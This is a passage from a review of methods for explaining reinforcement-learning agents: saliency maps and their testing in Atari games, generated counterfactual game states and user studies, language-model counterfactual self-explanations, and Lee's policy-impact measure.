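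Two of the three tests altered the game's picture. Annasamy and Sycara suspected that their Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorized positions, so they added a pellet next to a path it had followed in training. The agent ignored the pellet and made its usual moves. Their Space Invaders agent tended to shoot from the left edge, which suited the triangular formation of enemies it normally met. When they inverted the triangle, the agent still shot from the left and failed to clear the enemies. In the third test, Rupprecht and colleagues suspected that a submarine agent in Seaquest had not learned to surface for air. Over several runs, it mostly died of suffocation.

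Some of the other claims would be hard to test. One paper proposed that a Seaquest agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy. Atrey and colleagues object that no obvious experiment could disprove this. A testable version might be that the agent shoots at divers as often as at enemies, and shoots at them less often when an experimenter changes the diver's shape.

An untested claim can still be right. In one of the 11 papers, Greydanus and colleagues concluded that their Pong agent had overfitted to its particular opponent. Blüml and colleagues later found that agents miss the ball when the opponent's paddle is frozen. This supports the general conclusion, although Greydanus and colleagues were referring to a precise winning shot.

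To make such claims testable, Atrey and colleagues recommend a standard form:

{concepts X} are salient ⟹ the agent has learned {representation R}, resulting in {behaviour B}

A claim in this form must name the objects, what the network has supposedly learned about them, and what the agent should therefore do. An experimenter can then change the game's state while keeping those objects and check whether they remain salient. Atrey and colleagues tested three of their own claims this way, using agents trained with A2C, which learns a policy and a value estimate together. They measured an object's saliency by averaging over a box drawn around it.

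### The tunnel in Breakout

Breakout players like to knock a tunnel through the bricks so that the ball can bounce around above them. Saliency maps often highlight the bricks around the tunnel, and a popular explanation is that the agent has learned to recognize a partly complete tunnel and move the paddle to send the ball there.

Atrey and colleagues slid the whole wall of bricks sideways. The tunnel became less salient when it moved left and more salient when it moved right. The paddle was on the right, so its distance from the tunnel might have explained the difference. To test this, they also moved the ball and paddle to the far left, but this did not produce a matching pattern on that side. Mirroring the bricks also changed the saliency around the tunnel, whether or not they mirrored the ball and paddle too. They conclude that the saliency depended heavily on the tunnel's location, and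 not just on its presence or its position relative to the ball and paddle.

This result counts against the claim that the agent recognizes tunnels in general, but it does not show that the saliency map was wrong. Atrey and colleagues expected the saliency to follow the tunnel because an agent that understood tunnels would treat them all alike, but trained agents often fail to treat equivalent states alike. The network may have learned to respond to a tunnel in its usual place and not to its mirror image. If so, the map described the network correctly, and the viewer was wrong to generalize from one picture. The test measured saliency rather than aim, so counting how often the agent sent the ball towards the moved tunnel would help to settle this.

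### The score display in Amidar

In the saliency maps that Atrey and colleagues made for Amidar, the displayed score was often as salient as the player, even though it has no effect on which move is right. They suggested that the agent might use the score to guide its movement around the board. An agent that always takes the same path has the same score at each point along it, so it could choose its next move based on the score.

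They tested this by changing the displayed score in four ways:

- resetting it to 0 every 5 to 20 steps
- replacing it with a random number up to 200 every 5 to 20 steps
- fixing it at one value for the whole game
- starting it at 3,000 and lowering it at every step.

Across 50 games, each change altered the agent's average reward over the first 1,000 steps, usually because the agent died earlier. The score's saliency stayed close to normal throughout, so the maps did not indicate how much harm each change would do.

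The correlation between the change in reward and the change in object saliency was weak, between 0.04 and 0.27. According to the paper's text, this correlation was statistically significant for only one of the four changes, but its detailed figures show significance for all of them except the fixed score. This discrepancy hardly affects the conclusion, because with around 1,000 time steps even a weak correlation can be significant.

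The maps did well in one respect, because they highlighted the score and changing the score made the agent play worse. The experiment does not establish how the score affected play. As with the frozen paddle in Pong, an unfamiliar combination, such as a score of 50 on a nearly full board, might disrupt a network that had never used the score as a guide.

Lee suspected his deep Q-network of memorization because of blur saliency maps of three moments in a game of Amidar, with the normal board and with an added segment. The player is highly salient in these maps, as it should be, but the score is often more salient than the enemies.

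The score experiment makes his suspicion plausible, though it used a different type of agent. But some of Lee's maps show what affects the network's estimate of the state's value. A higher score means the player has filled more of the board and has less reward left to collect, so a good estimate might well depend on the score. Saliency in those maps is therefore weaker evidence of memorized moves than saliency in maps of how the agent compares its actions.

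### Enemies near and far

Atrey and colleagues thought that enemies in the Amidar saliency maps lit up as they approached the player. A natural explanation was that the agent had learned to spot and avoid nearby enemies. To test this, they measured each enemy's saliency and distance from the player over 1,000 frames, then moved salient enemies closer or farther away and measured again.

For object maps, the relation between an enemy's distance and its salience in ordinary play was weak and inconsistent across the five enemies. Moving an enemy had almost no effect, with correlations between −0.06 and 0.04. For blur maps, all five enemies were somewhat more salient when they were close in ordinary play, with correlations between −0.19 and −0.32. When the experimenters moved the enemies, the correlations ranged from −0.13 to 0.13. The pattern in ordinary play may have come from something that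 tends to accompany closeness, such as a particular stage of the game.

These maps could also be accurate, because an agent that had memorized a safe path would not need to track its distance from the enemies. Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring hypotheses but cannot establish an explanation without further tests. Their evidence comes from two games and one type of agent, and they chose the hypotheses after watching the maps. This evidence shows that a plausible interpretation of a map can fail, but not how often that happens.

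### Generating a state in which the agent acts differently

*Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (Olson, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) cites these results and a 2018 finding that some saliency methods produce the same map even after an experimenter randomizes the network's parameters. It proposes showing the viewer a second game screen instead. If the agent takes action a in state s, the new screen s′ should differ from s as little as possible but lead the agent to take another action, a′. In one Space Invaders example, the agent moves left and shoots, but would have moved right if one enemy had been missing.

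Their method treats the trained agent as two parts. The larger part turns the screen into a list of numbers z, the agent's internal representation, and the last layer turns z into a probability for each action. Several additional networks then learn from millions of frames of the agent's play:

1. An *encoder* compresses each screen into 16 numbers.
2. A *discriminator* learns to predict the agent's action probabilities from those 16 numbers. The encoder simultaneously learns to make this impossible, so its numbers come to describe the scene without whatever determines the action.
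3. A *generator* learns to redraw the screen from the 16 numbers and the agent's action probabilities. Since the encoder has removed the information about the action, the generator has to take it from the probabilities.

After training, a user can keep the 16 numbers but supply different action probabilities, and the generator will draw a similar-looking screen that suits the other action. Without the discriminator, the generator could redraw the original screen without using the probabilities.

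Assigning a probability of 100% to the desired action tends to give poor pictures, because the agent rarely produces such a distribution. Olson and colleagues therefore train another network, a Wasserstein autoencoder, to compress z into a representation w in which small steps lead to realistic values. Starting from the original value w₀, they search for the w that minimizes

‖w − w₀‖² + log(1 − p(a′ | w))

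where p(a′ | w) is the probability of the desired action. The squared distance keeps w close to the original, and the logarithm falls as the desired action becomes more likely. The generator then draws a screen from the resulting action probabilities and the encoder's 16 numbers.

This procedure does not guarantee that the agent will take action a′ when given the finished picture. The search pushes the agent's internal representation towards that action, but the generator may draw a screen that gives the agent a different representation. The generator is particularly weak at drawing small objects, and shots in Space Invaders occasionally vanish. In one Seaquest picture, it drew two submarines, although the game has only one.

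### Translating one action's screens into another's

Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023), in *GANterfactual-RL*, replace this arrangement with image translation, the technique that turns a photograph of a horse into one of a zebra while leaving the background alone. They sort the game's screens by the action that the agent takes in each:

Aᵢ = {s : π(s) = aᵢ}

Each group contains the screens where Pac-Man takes the same action, such as going left. A translation network called StarGAN then learns to convert a screen from any group into one that belongs to another. It is trained to produce screens that look real, that a classifier assigns to the desired action, and that can be translated back to the original. The last requirement discourages changes unrelated to the action.

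The classifier learns to imitate the agent from the agent's labelled screens. The generator can therefore produce a picture that the classifier matches to the intended action but that does not lead the agent to take it. This method has no guarantee either, but Huber and colleagues ran the agents on the generated pictures to measure how often they took the intended action. They trained three Ms. Pac-Man agents with different rewards and reused two Space Invaders agents from the earlier work, one of which could not see its own ship.

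| Agent | Intended action, Huber | Intended action, Olson | Pixel values unchanged, Huber | Pixel values unchanged, Olson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man, blue ghosts | 59% | 28% | 73% | 33% |
| Pac-Man, power pills | 49% | 20% | 70% | 32% |
| Pac-Man, survival | 46% | 20% | 45% | 32% |
| Space Invaders, normal | 70% | 18% | 97% | 89% |
| Space Invaders, flawed | 53% | 17% | 96% | 94% |

The newer method succeeded two to four times as often while changing less of the picture. Part of its advantage came from cleaner training data. The method's success rate for the blue-ghost agent fell from 59% to 45% when Huber and colleagues trained it without removing duplicate screens or balancing the actions. The older method's rates are little better than chance, since an agent that picked one of five or six actions at random would match the intended one 17% to 20% of the time.

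These figures may be inaccurate for both methods. The agents need four consecutive frames, but the generators produce only one, so Huber and colleagues gave the agents four copies of that frame. The copies show no movement, which could by itself change an agent's action. Giving the agents four copies of an unaltered frame would show how often this happens.

If an explainer kept only the generated pictures on which the agent takes the intended action, they would all pass the test, but a flaw in the drawing might still have changed the action. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reproduces a picture, made with Olson and colleagues' method, in which the agent supposedly moves left although Ms. Pac-Man is missing from the screen. Such a picture doesn't explain what would make the agent turn left in a real game.

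### What viewers learned from generated states

Olson and colleagues first tested whether their generated pictures looked real. Thirty people without expertise in machine learning played Space Invaders for five minutes, then rated 30 pictures from 1 (completely fake) to 6 (completely real). Real screens averaged 4.97, generated ones 4.00, and those from a stripped-down version of the method 1.93. The paper reports no statistically significant difference between the real and generated screens, but a gap of almost a full point is noticeable, and a non-significant result from 30 people does not show that the two looked equally real.

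In a second study, 60 people tried to identify which of two Space Invaders agents was flawed. The researchers had trained one agent normally and the other with its own ship hidden. The two earned almost the same scores, and their play looked similar. Participants watched a video of each agent, said which one was malfunctioning and guessed which object it could not see. They then examined ten explanations for each agent and answered again.

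Half of the participants saw generated states. The other half saw real screens chosen from 25 million recorded frames. In these screens, the agent had taken a different action, but its internal representation was close to the current one.

| | Found the flawed agent before | Found it after | Named the hidden object after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated states | 57% | 90% | 60% |
| Nearest real screens | 63% | 47% | 17% |

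Nobody in either group had identified the specific flaw from the videos. The real screens were faithful to the game, but they often differed from the current screen in many ways, such as having far more enemies, and participants found them confusing. Both groups had the same practice and the same kind of summary chart of their own answers, so neither can explain why only one group improved.

This study used the two Space Invaders agents in the table above. When Huber and colleagues applied the same published method to them, the agents took the intended action only 17% or 18% of the time. Viewers seem to have reached the right diagnosis from pictures whose captions were mostly false. Huber and colleagues suggest this is possible because a viewer can find out what an agent cannot see just by noticing which object never changes. In the flawed agent's pictures, the ship never moved. The pictures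 could therefore show which objects mattered to the agent even if they were wrong about what it would do.

Olson and colleagues also used a stronger setting for the flawed agent's generator than for most of their other generators, to make the changes more visible, so viewers may have noticed differences that came from the settings. This would help them pick out the flawed agent, but not obviously help them identify the ship as the hidden object.

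### Understanding an agent's strategy

Huber and colleagues set a harder task. Their three Ms. Pac-Man agents could all see the whole game but were trained on different rewards. The first received the game's usual reward, which is largest for eating blue ghosts. The second was rewarded only for eating power pills, and the third for each step it survived. For each agent, online participants saw five important moments from its play and were asked to pick the objects that mattered most to its strategy. One group saw only these moments, while two others could also move a slider to turn each screen into a generated counterfactual.

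Participants without counterfactuals averaged 0.80 out of 3 points, those with Olson and colleagues' method averaged 1.18, and those with the new method averaged 1.65. Huber and colleagues had expected the older method to mislead people because so few of its pictures changed the agent's action as intended, so they were surprised that participants did better with it than without counterfactuals. Their one-sided test was designed to detect harm, so it could not confirm a benefit.

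The groups were recruited in equal numbers, but the researchers excluded anyone who never looked at a counterfactual, a rule that could only apply to the groups that had them. This left 30 people in the group without counterfactuals, 28 in the group with the older method and 23 in the group with the new one. Those left in the last group may have been more careful on average, which would exaggerate the benefit.

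A better understanding of strategy did not help people choose an agent for a job. All three groups did about equally well at picking which of two agents should play for points or for survival. The task also required knowledge of Pac-Man. The survival agent lasted an average of 6,490 steps and scored 944 points, while the blue-ghost agent scored 2,036 points in 708 steps, contrary to the common assumption that an agent that survives longer will score more.

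The explanations also did not make participants more satisfied. In the strategy task, satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 5 averaged 3.77 without counterfactuals and 3.20 with the older method, and the new method's pictures did not raise it either. Several participants complained about visual flaws. People's opinions of an explanation are therefore a poor measure of how useful it is to them, let alone whether it is true.

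Huber and colleagues report that in an earlier study, people shown saliency maps earned 37% of the maximum score on a similar task, no improvement over seeing the selected moments alone. Participants shown the new counterfactuals earned a little over half of the maximum, but the two studies differed, so only the comparisons within each study are reliable.

### Newer generators for agents

Only five of the 54 works on explaining agents' actions in the 2025 survey used counterfactual states, while saliency maps were the most common approach. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) notes that researchers have so far used counterfactual states only in simplified environments such as grid worlds and Atari games. There is little evidence on whether generated states would be accurate or helpful for the robots and driverless cars discussed earlier.

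Some newer work combines saliency maps with what-if states. *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (2024) presents VisionMask, which makes an importance map for a chosen action and then removes the marked regions to see whether the agent still takes it. In a scene from Super Mario Bros, the agent jumped to the right. Removing a brick changed its action, while removing the ground behind Mario did not. This tests the map directly on the agent. The test is most convincing when the game could produce the edited picture, such as a level without that brick.

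Another approach uses a world model, a network that usually learns to predict the next state from the present state and an action. Some agents already train one to help them plan. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) adds a reverse world model to the DreamerV3 agent. This model learns to predict the earlier state from the action and the later state. When a user names an action that the agent did not take, the reverse model reconstructs a state that could have preceded the outcome of that action.

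The user can then compare the reconstructed state with the real one to see what would have had to be different. But the reverse model is trained to reconstruct the past accurately, which does not by itself ensure that the agent would choose the named action in the reconstructed state, so its pictures need the same check as those of Huber and colleagues.

*Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains agents whose actions are quantities, such as a dose or a steering angle, without generating states. It builds on earlier work that looks for a slightly different sequence of actions with a better outcome. Such an explanation shows what the agent could have done better, but not which feature of the situation led to its choice.

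### Language models that predict their own changes of answer

A language model can write its own counterfactual. After the model answers a question, a researcher asks it to edit the question so that its answer would be different, then gives it the edited question and compares the new answer with the predicted one. Most of these tests concern single answers, such as the rating of a film review, rather than an agent's actions over many steps.

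The check is simpler than for game screens because the model's edit is already text it can read, so no frame has to be copied four times. But the researcher has to start a new conversation. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (2025) found that leaving the original answer and the editing instruction in view strongly affected the model's next answer. If they are left in, the researcher may be measuring whether the model stays consistent with its earlier text rather than whether the edit would have changed its decision.

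In the paper's example, a model has to revise a mathematics problem so that the answer becomes 25, but the correct answer to its revised problem is 22. The edit is mathematically wrong, but it fails as an explanation of the model only if the model also answers something other than 25 when given the revised problem. If the model repeated its mistake and answered 25, it would have correctly predicted its own answer. The distinction matters less for film reviews, where the only thing to predict is the model's opinion.

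All but one of the models in that study could consistently produce counterfactuals, though they differed widely in how much of the text they changed. Large edits are easy to get right but reveal little. If a model rewrites a hostile review as a glowing one, its own rating will almost certainly change, but the edit doesn't show which words were decisive. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) found a trade-off between making an edit small and making it work, so the more informative edits were less reliable.

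*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models do better on this test. Their edits changed their own decisions more often and increasingly targeted the passages that people had marked as the relevant evidence. Prompts that guided the model with a rationale produced smaller edits that agreed better with human judgement but changed the model's decision less often. Readers would probably find these explanations more convincing, although they were less accurate about the model.

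The same test would work for a language-model agent that chooses between tools. A researcher could ask the agent what change to a tool's description would have led it to call a different tool, then make that change in a fresh run and see which tool it calls. This would test the agent's explanation of one choice in one context. Because the edited description may also affect later steps, the researcher would have to repeat the test at each step the explanation is meant to cover.

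## Whether failure in imagined states defeats an explanation

An experimenter can run an agent in an edited state and check whether it acts as someone predicted. A correct prediction still leaves open why the agent acted that way. Lee hoped to answer such questions by asking what an agent would do if, for example, an enemy were absent. After the Amidar results, he argued that the agents' failures undermine this method. His argument comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

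1. To explain an agent's choice is to say what would have happened if some feature of its situation had been different.
2. This comparison gives the reason for the choice only if the agent's response to the changed situation reflects the change in that feature.
3. After a small semantic change, a trained agent's response reflects the unfamiliarity of the new state instead.
4. Comparing the real state with the imagined one therefore does not give the reason for the choice.

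In the abstract of his 2020 proposal, Lee wrote that poor generalization made explanations of the learned behaviour "impossible". In his 2022 dissertation, he calls them difficult, because the agent has not explored enough to predict what would happen in the imagined state. The evidence better supports this weaker claim, since premise 3 does not hold equally for every change. The Amidar agent still earned 62% of its usual reward on a board with an added segment, so many of its moves must have suited the altered board.

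The argument also assumes that the agent is competent. Lee expected high-performing agents to understand their environment and act for the best outcome in any situation. If they did, the outcomes would explain the agent's choice. For example, it went left because it would have been caught on the right. People often explain one another's actions this way, but the explanation doesn't work for an agent that plays badly in the imagined state, because the outcome there may have nothing to do with what guided its choice in the real one.

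### Three levels of causal question

Lee takes his account of explanation from Judea Pearl, who sorts causal questions into three levels. In a maze game, they might be:

- *Association.* Does the agent turn left more often when there is an enemy on its right?
- *Intervention.* If an experimenter puts an enemy on its right, will the agent turn left?
- *Counterfactuals.* The agent has just turned left with an enemy on its right. Would it have done so without the enemy?

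Recordings of normal play are enough to answer the association question. The counterfactual question is usually the hardest, because nobody can rerun the past. The survey *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2022) gives the example of asking whether aspirin cured a headache. But for an agent in a simulator, an experimenter can restore the saved moment, delete the enemy and run the network again. If the agent chooses partly at random, the experimenter can reuse the same random numbers.

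### Which questions the failures affect

Someone asking for an explanation may want to know what the agent would have done, what would have happened as a result, or which feature the agent relied on. The failures affect these questions differently.

Failures in imagined states don't undermine an explanation of what the agent would have done in those states. If the agent stands still when the experimenter runs it without the enemy, then it would have stood still, even if that is a poor choice.

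Failure in imagined states makes it harder to find out which feature the agent relied on. If an enemy is edited out of a state and the agent acts differently, it may be responding to the enemy's absence or to the unfamiliar screen. More tests can often show which.

Outcomes are the most misleading, because what the agent earns in an edited state also reflects its own mistakes there. The Amidar agent earned 62% less with enemies removed, although their absence makes the game no harder. Someone who attributed that loss to the missing enemies would wrongly conclude that enemies help the player.

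The agent's own estimates of its return are no better a guide to outcomes, since the Amidar network tended to overestimate in edited states. But even a wrong estimate explains a deep Q-network's choice in a narrow sense, because the agent turns left when its estimate for left is highest. It doesn't explain which features of the screen produced the estimate.

### An enemy removed

Suppose an agent in a maze reaches a junction with an enemy close by on the right, and turns left. An experimenter then restores that state but removes the enemy, and the agent stands still.

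The agent may avoid enemies, moving away when one comes near and otherwise standing still. Or it may have learned to turn left on this particular screen, and its network may produce standing still on screens it does not recognize. The second possibility is realistic because the Amidar agent mostly stood still when segments were already full.

A formal definition of cause does not distinguish the two agents. Lee cites Halpern and Pearl, who call an event an actual cause if it happened, the effect would not have happened without it, and it includes nothing irrelevant. The enemy's presence meets this definition for both agents, since neither would have turned left without it, but only one of them was avoiding the enemy.

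Other small changes to the same moment can tell them apart:

| Change to the saved moment | An agent that avoids nearby enemies | An agent that stops on unfamiliar screens |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the nearby enemy | Stands still | Stands still |
| Remove a distant enemy | Turns left | Stands still |
| Change one digit of the score | Turns left | Stands still |
| Move the nearby enemy from right to left | Turns right | Stands still |

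One trial proves little, so the experimenter should repeat the test at many saved moments. Suppose removing the nearby enemy stops the left turn at 90 moments out of 100. If removing a distant enemy stops it at 85, nearly all of the effect comes from changing the screen in any way. If removing the distant enemy stops it at only 5, the nearby enemy matters in particular.

The irrelevant changes should be about as disruptive to the network as the relevant one. Deleting a distant enemy alters about as many pixels as deleting a nearby one, but the network may respond very differently. It may have learned to ignore distant enemies, yet fail to recognize a junction when the enemy that has always been close by is gone. The experimenter can check this by measuring how far each change moves the network's internal representation, as Witty and colleagues did in Amidar.

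Moving the enemy to the other side is a stronger test because it calls for a specific new action. An agent that chose among five actions at random would turn right about 20 times in 100. If the trained agent turns right 90 times in 100, unfamiliarity alone is a poor explanation for its behavior.

Pearl's distinction between necessity and sufficiency suggests another test. Removing the enemy shows whether it was necessary for the left turn. To test whether an enemy is sufficient, the experimenter adds one on the right at moments when no enemy was near and the agent did not turn left. The agent should now turn left if it avoids enemies, but there is no reason to expect a left turn if it merely reacts badly to edits.

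Real agents may do some of both. The tests then give the size of each effect instead of a single reason.

### Accurate descriptions of bad policies

One objection to Lee's argument is that an explanation should describe the policy the agent has, not the one a competent agent would have. If the agent turned left only because it recognized the screen, that is the correct explanation, and the imagined states helped to find it.

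This objection is sound, but it changes what explanations can offer. An explanation such as "It avoids enemies" covers many situations with one rule. If an agent responds erratically to edited screens, each imagined state may add only one more fact about that state. A description built from such facts is accurate but gives little help in predicting what the agent will do next.

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories* (2022) tested whether people learn from such descriptions. Participants watched an agent act in unfamiliar states like those it would later face, then picked its behaviour in a new situation from three options. They were right 36.38% of the time, while guessing would give 33.3%, so accurate examples of behaviour in unfamiliar states were not enough to make these agents predictable. They still did significantly better than participants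 who had watched the agent in random states or at moments when its choice mattered most, whom the clips seem to have misled. In a second task, evaluating policies, the type of clip made no significant difference.

A failure can also be informative, which counts against premise 3. In the constructed ball game described earlier, the agent that follows the opponent's paddle makes systematic errors, going to whatever height the experimenter freezes that paddle at. The agent is responding to a feature of the state, though the wrong one, so its failure in the imagined state shows why it plays well in the real one.

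Not every failure has a pattern like this. Lee's argument is strongest when an agent fails and no simple rule predicts its mistakes.

### Keeping to states that play can reach

Another way to avoid unfamiliar states, which Gajcin and Dusparic discuss, is to collect realistic ones by running the agent's own policy and recording the states it visits. An explainer would then search this collection for a similar state in which the agent acted differently. The agent has experience of all these states, so premise 3 no longer applies.

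Testing agents only on states that can arise in play makes many questions impossible to ask. Because Amidar has no randomness, an agent that always takes the action it rates highest plays the same game every time. That game has only one state at step 500 and none with an enemy missing. Including states that other policies could reach would add new player positions and patterns of full segments, but still no states with an enemy missing.

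This restriction also hides shortcuts. In the ball game, it excludes the only states that could show whether the agent follows the ball or the opponent's paddle.

Gajcin and Dusparic see a related limit when the imagined change is to an agent's goal. If a user asks whether an agent pursuing goal A would have acted differently under goal B, the agent's own play is unlikely to include an example, because its policy pursues A in that situation. In their taxi example, a passenger wonders why the car is taking a long route. The answer is that the car is on its way to collect someone else, and would have taken the shorter route if its goal had been to deliver the current passenger. The Amidar agent did not have separate goals, so this type of explanation does not apply to it.

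Gajcin and Dusparic also consider whether a player could reach the imagined state from the present one. In a chess example, an algorithm looks for a position in which a particular move would be best. It finds one that closely resembles the original, but no sequence of legal moves leads to it from there. They object that such a position gives the user no advice to follow. That is a good reason to reject it as advice, but a weaker one if the user wants to know what the program responds to, since the program can evaluate the position even if no one could reach it.

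### Inputs the network never learned from

Researchers who explain text classifiers face a similar problem. To measure how much a word matters, they often replace it with a placeholder and record how far the network's confidence falls. The placeholder may never have appeared in the network's training data for the task. Critics therefore argued that nobody can tell whether the missing word or the strange input caused the drop.

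Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, reject this version of the criticism. They say that, for a particular trained network, replacing the word clearly caused the change in output. A network trained on such inputs might have responded differently, but it would be a different network. The same reply applies to the agent that stands still when its enemy disappears.

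Hase and colleagues give another reason to distrust the explanation. People expect it to reflect what the network learned from its data, but on inputs unlike any in the data, the output depends heavily on the network's random starting values and its designers' choices. The researchers call such explanations "socially misaligned", meaning that they convey a different kind of information than people expect.

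Their example is a network that learns to rate single words as positive or negative. Replacing the word with a placeholder always produces the same input, the placeholder alone. Suppose two networks both give "good" a 95% chance of being positive, but one happens to give the placeholder 90% and the other 20%. The importance of "good", measured by the drop in probability, is then 5 percentage points in the first network and 75 in the second, although both learned the same thing about the word.

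This suggests training several agents with different random seeds and making the same edit to each one's input state. If removing the enemy makes nearly all of them stand still, the response probably comes from something they share, such as the training game or the network's design. If the agents respond differently, their responses depend largely on chance. Avery and colleagues found such disagreement among Atari agents, which suggests that chance often plays a part.

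Hase and colleagues' remedy is to train networks on altered inputs too. For every training text, they add a copy that keeps only 5% to 50% of its words, with the same correct answer. Across six datasets, this lowered accuracy on normal texts by an average of 0.7 points but raised accuracy on texts with missing words by up to 22.9 points.

The explanations then scored worse on standard measures, such as how far confidence falls when the supposedly important words are removed. For explanations found by random search, this fall shrank by as much as 24 points. Hase and colleagues argue that the earlier scores were too high because strange inputs easily push a network's confidence to an extreme. They acknowledge that their training does not completely remove the random seed's influence.

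An agent could similarly train on boards with missing enemies. The simulator would supply the rewards, so nobody would have to assume that the right answer stays the same after the change. But this would produce a new agent, whose responses would not explain the old one. The training might also fail, as it apparently did for the Amidar agent that trained with enemies removed.

### Comparing two policies

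In 2020, Lee planned to avoid the problem by building an agent that learns the causal structure of its environment, but his dissertation changes the policy instead of the state. Lee compares the agent's policy, π₀, with a baseline policy, π₁. The agent follows π₀ until it first reaches a chosen state s\*, then either continues with π₀ or switches to π₁ for the rest of the game. The *impact* of s\* is the average return without the switch minus the average return with it, both measured from the start of the game. Lee searches for the state with the greatest impact and builds the explanation around it.

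The calculation uses the *occupancy frequency* of each state, which counts how often the agent arrives there, with later visits counting for less:

K(s′) = the sum over t = 0, 1, 2, … of γᵗ · P(sₜ₊₁ = s′)

Suppose that γ is 0.9 and the agent is certain to be in some state after one step and has a 50% chance of being there after three. If it is never there at other times, the state's occupancy frequency is 1 + 0.81 × 0.5, or about 1.4. Multiplying each state's frequency by the reward for arriving there, and adding up the results, gives the value of the start state:

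V(s₀) = the sum over all states of R(s) · K(s)

Lee splits each frequency into L, which counts arrivals up to and including the first arrival at s\*, and M, which counts later ones. The value splits in the same way, into reward collected before and after s\*. The earlier part is identical with or without the switch, so only the later part affects the impact. Unless s\* is a start state, Lee's equations reduce to

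impact(s\*) = γ · L(s\*) · [V_π₀(s\*) − V_π₁(s\*)]

L(s\*) depends on how likely the agent is to reach s\* and how soon. A state therefore has a large impact only if the agent is reasonably likely to reach it and the two policies then lead to different returns.

### A lava grid and a hand of blackjack

Lee's first test uses a textbook grid, four cells wide and three high. The agent starts in a corner, loses 0.04 per step, and ends with +1 at the goal or −1 in lava. Each move goes as intended 80% of the time and sideways otherwise. The optimal policy keeps away from the lava, while the baseline takes the shortest path.

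Lee compares impact with two simpler measures. The one-step difference is the loss from taking the baseline's action once in a cell and then returning to the agent's own policy. The value difference is the loss from following the baseline from that cell onward, however unlikely the agent is to be there. The table gives all three measures for four cells, numbered by column and row from the start at (0, 0).

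| Cell | One-step difference | Value difference | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.038 | 0.191 | 0.029 |
| (2, 0) | 0.045 | 0.146 | 0.008 |
| (2, 1) | 0.066 | 0.081 | 0.008 |
| (3, 0) | 0.049 | 0.182 | 0.000 |

Cell (3, 0) shows the advantage of measuring impact. The optimal and baseline policies lead to very different returns from there, but an agent following the optimal policy hardly ever visits it. The greatest impact is at (1, 0), next to the start, where the agent often arrives by slipping sideways. From there, the optimal policy takes the agent back towards the safe route, while the baseline takes it on past the lava.

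The results separate the measures less clearly than Lee claims. He writes that both simpler measures select (2, 1), but by his own figures the value difference is greatest at (1, 0), the same cell that impact selects. He also gives the start cell an impact of zero. By his definition, switching there should reduce the value by the full difference at the start, 0.029, as much as switching at (1, 0) does. His formula for the switched policy does not cover start states, which probably explains the zero.

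Lee rejects the one-step difference because it ignores how likely a state is. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (2023) found another problem with selecting states by the differences between actions' values. The study used videos to show what would follow if an agent took one alternative action. In the selected states, the agents tended to return to their original path at once, so the videos of the two paths were almost identical, a problem that Lee's permanent switch avoids.

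His second test compares optimal play in blackjack with the dealer's rule of drawing until the total is at least 17. The state with the most impact has the player on 16. Lee gives the dealer's total as 10 in one place and 5 in others. The outcomes fit 5, because a player who stands on 16 can win only if the dealer goes over 21. Lee puts the chance of that at 42%, which is about right for a dealer showing 5 and far too high for one showing 10. A player who follows the dealer's rule in this state wins 25% of the time and loses 70%. The stated impact is 0.029, the same as in the grid, so it may be a copying error.

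### What policy comparison needs and leaves out

To calculate impact, Lee needs the probability of every transition between states and must repeat the calculation for each candidate state. This is easy for a grid with nine cells to act in. In Amidar, the 88 segments alone have more than 10²⁶ combinations of full and empty. Lee suggests grouping states and estimating the frequencies from samples, but he did not test this. An experimenter with a simulator could estimate the impact of a single chosen state by running both versions many times.

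The explanation also depends on the baseline, which someone has to choose. Standing on 16 might look excellent compared with the dealer's rule but unremarkable compared with a good amateur's play. In *Counterfactual Explanation Policies in RL*, Deshmukh and Srivatsan R. (2023) instead generate the second policy automatically. Their method searches for the smallest change to the agent's policy that would raise or lower its return to a chosen level. The user must then work out how the new policy behaves differently.

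Lee's approach only partly avoids unfamiliar states. The agent reaches s\* through its own play, so the state is familiar to its policy, but it may be unfamiliar to the baseline. This caused no problems in Lee's tests, because both policies specified a sensible action for every state. If the baseline were a trained network, however, it might never have encountered s\*, and a large impact could then mean only that the baseline fails there. Neither of Lee's tests involved a neural network, and he did not test the explanations on people.

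Even a perfect calculation would not show why the agent at the junction turned left. The agent's policy would do better than a baseline that turns right because it escapes the enemy, but this would be true whether the agent avoids enemies or has memorized the screen. Lee cites a distinction between explaining an individual decision and justifying it by showing that the model makes good choices. By that standard, policy comparison is closer to justification.

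Impact could still help direct the search for reasons. An experimenter could use it to find the moments when an agent's choices matter most, then edit one feature at a time at those moments, with irrelevant changes as controls.
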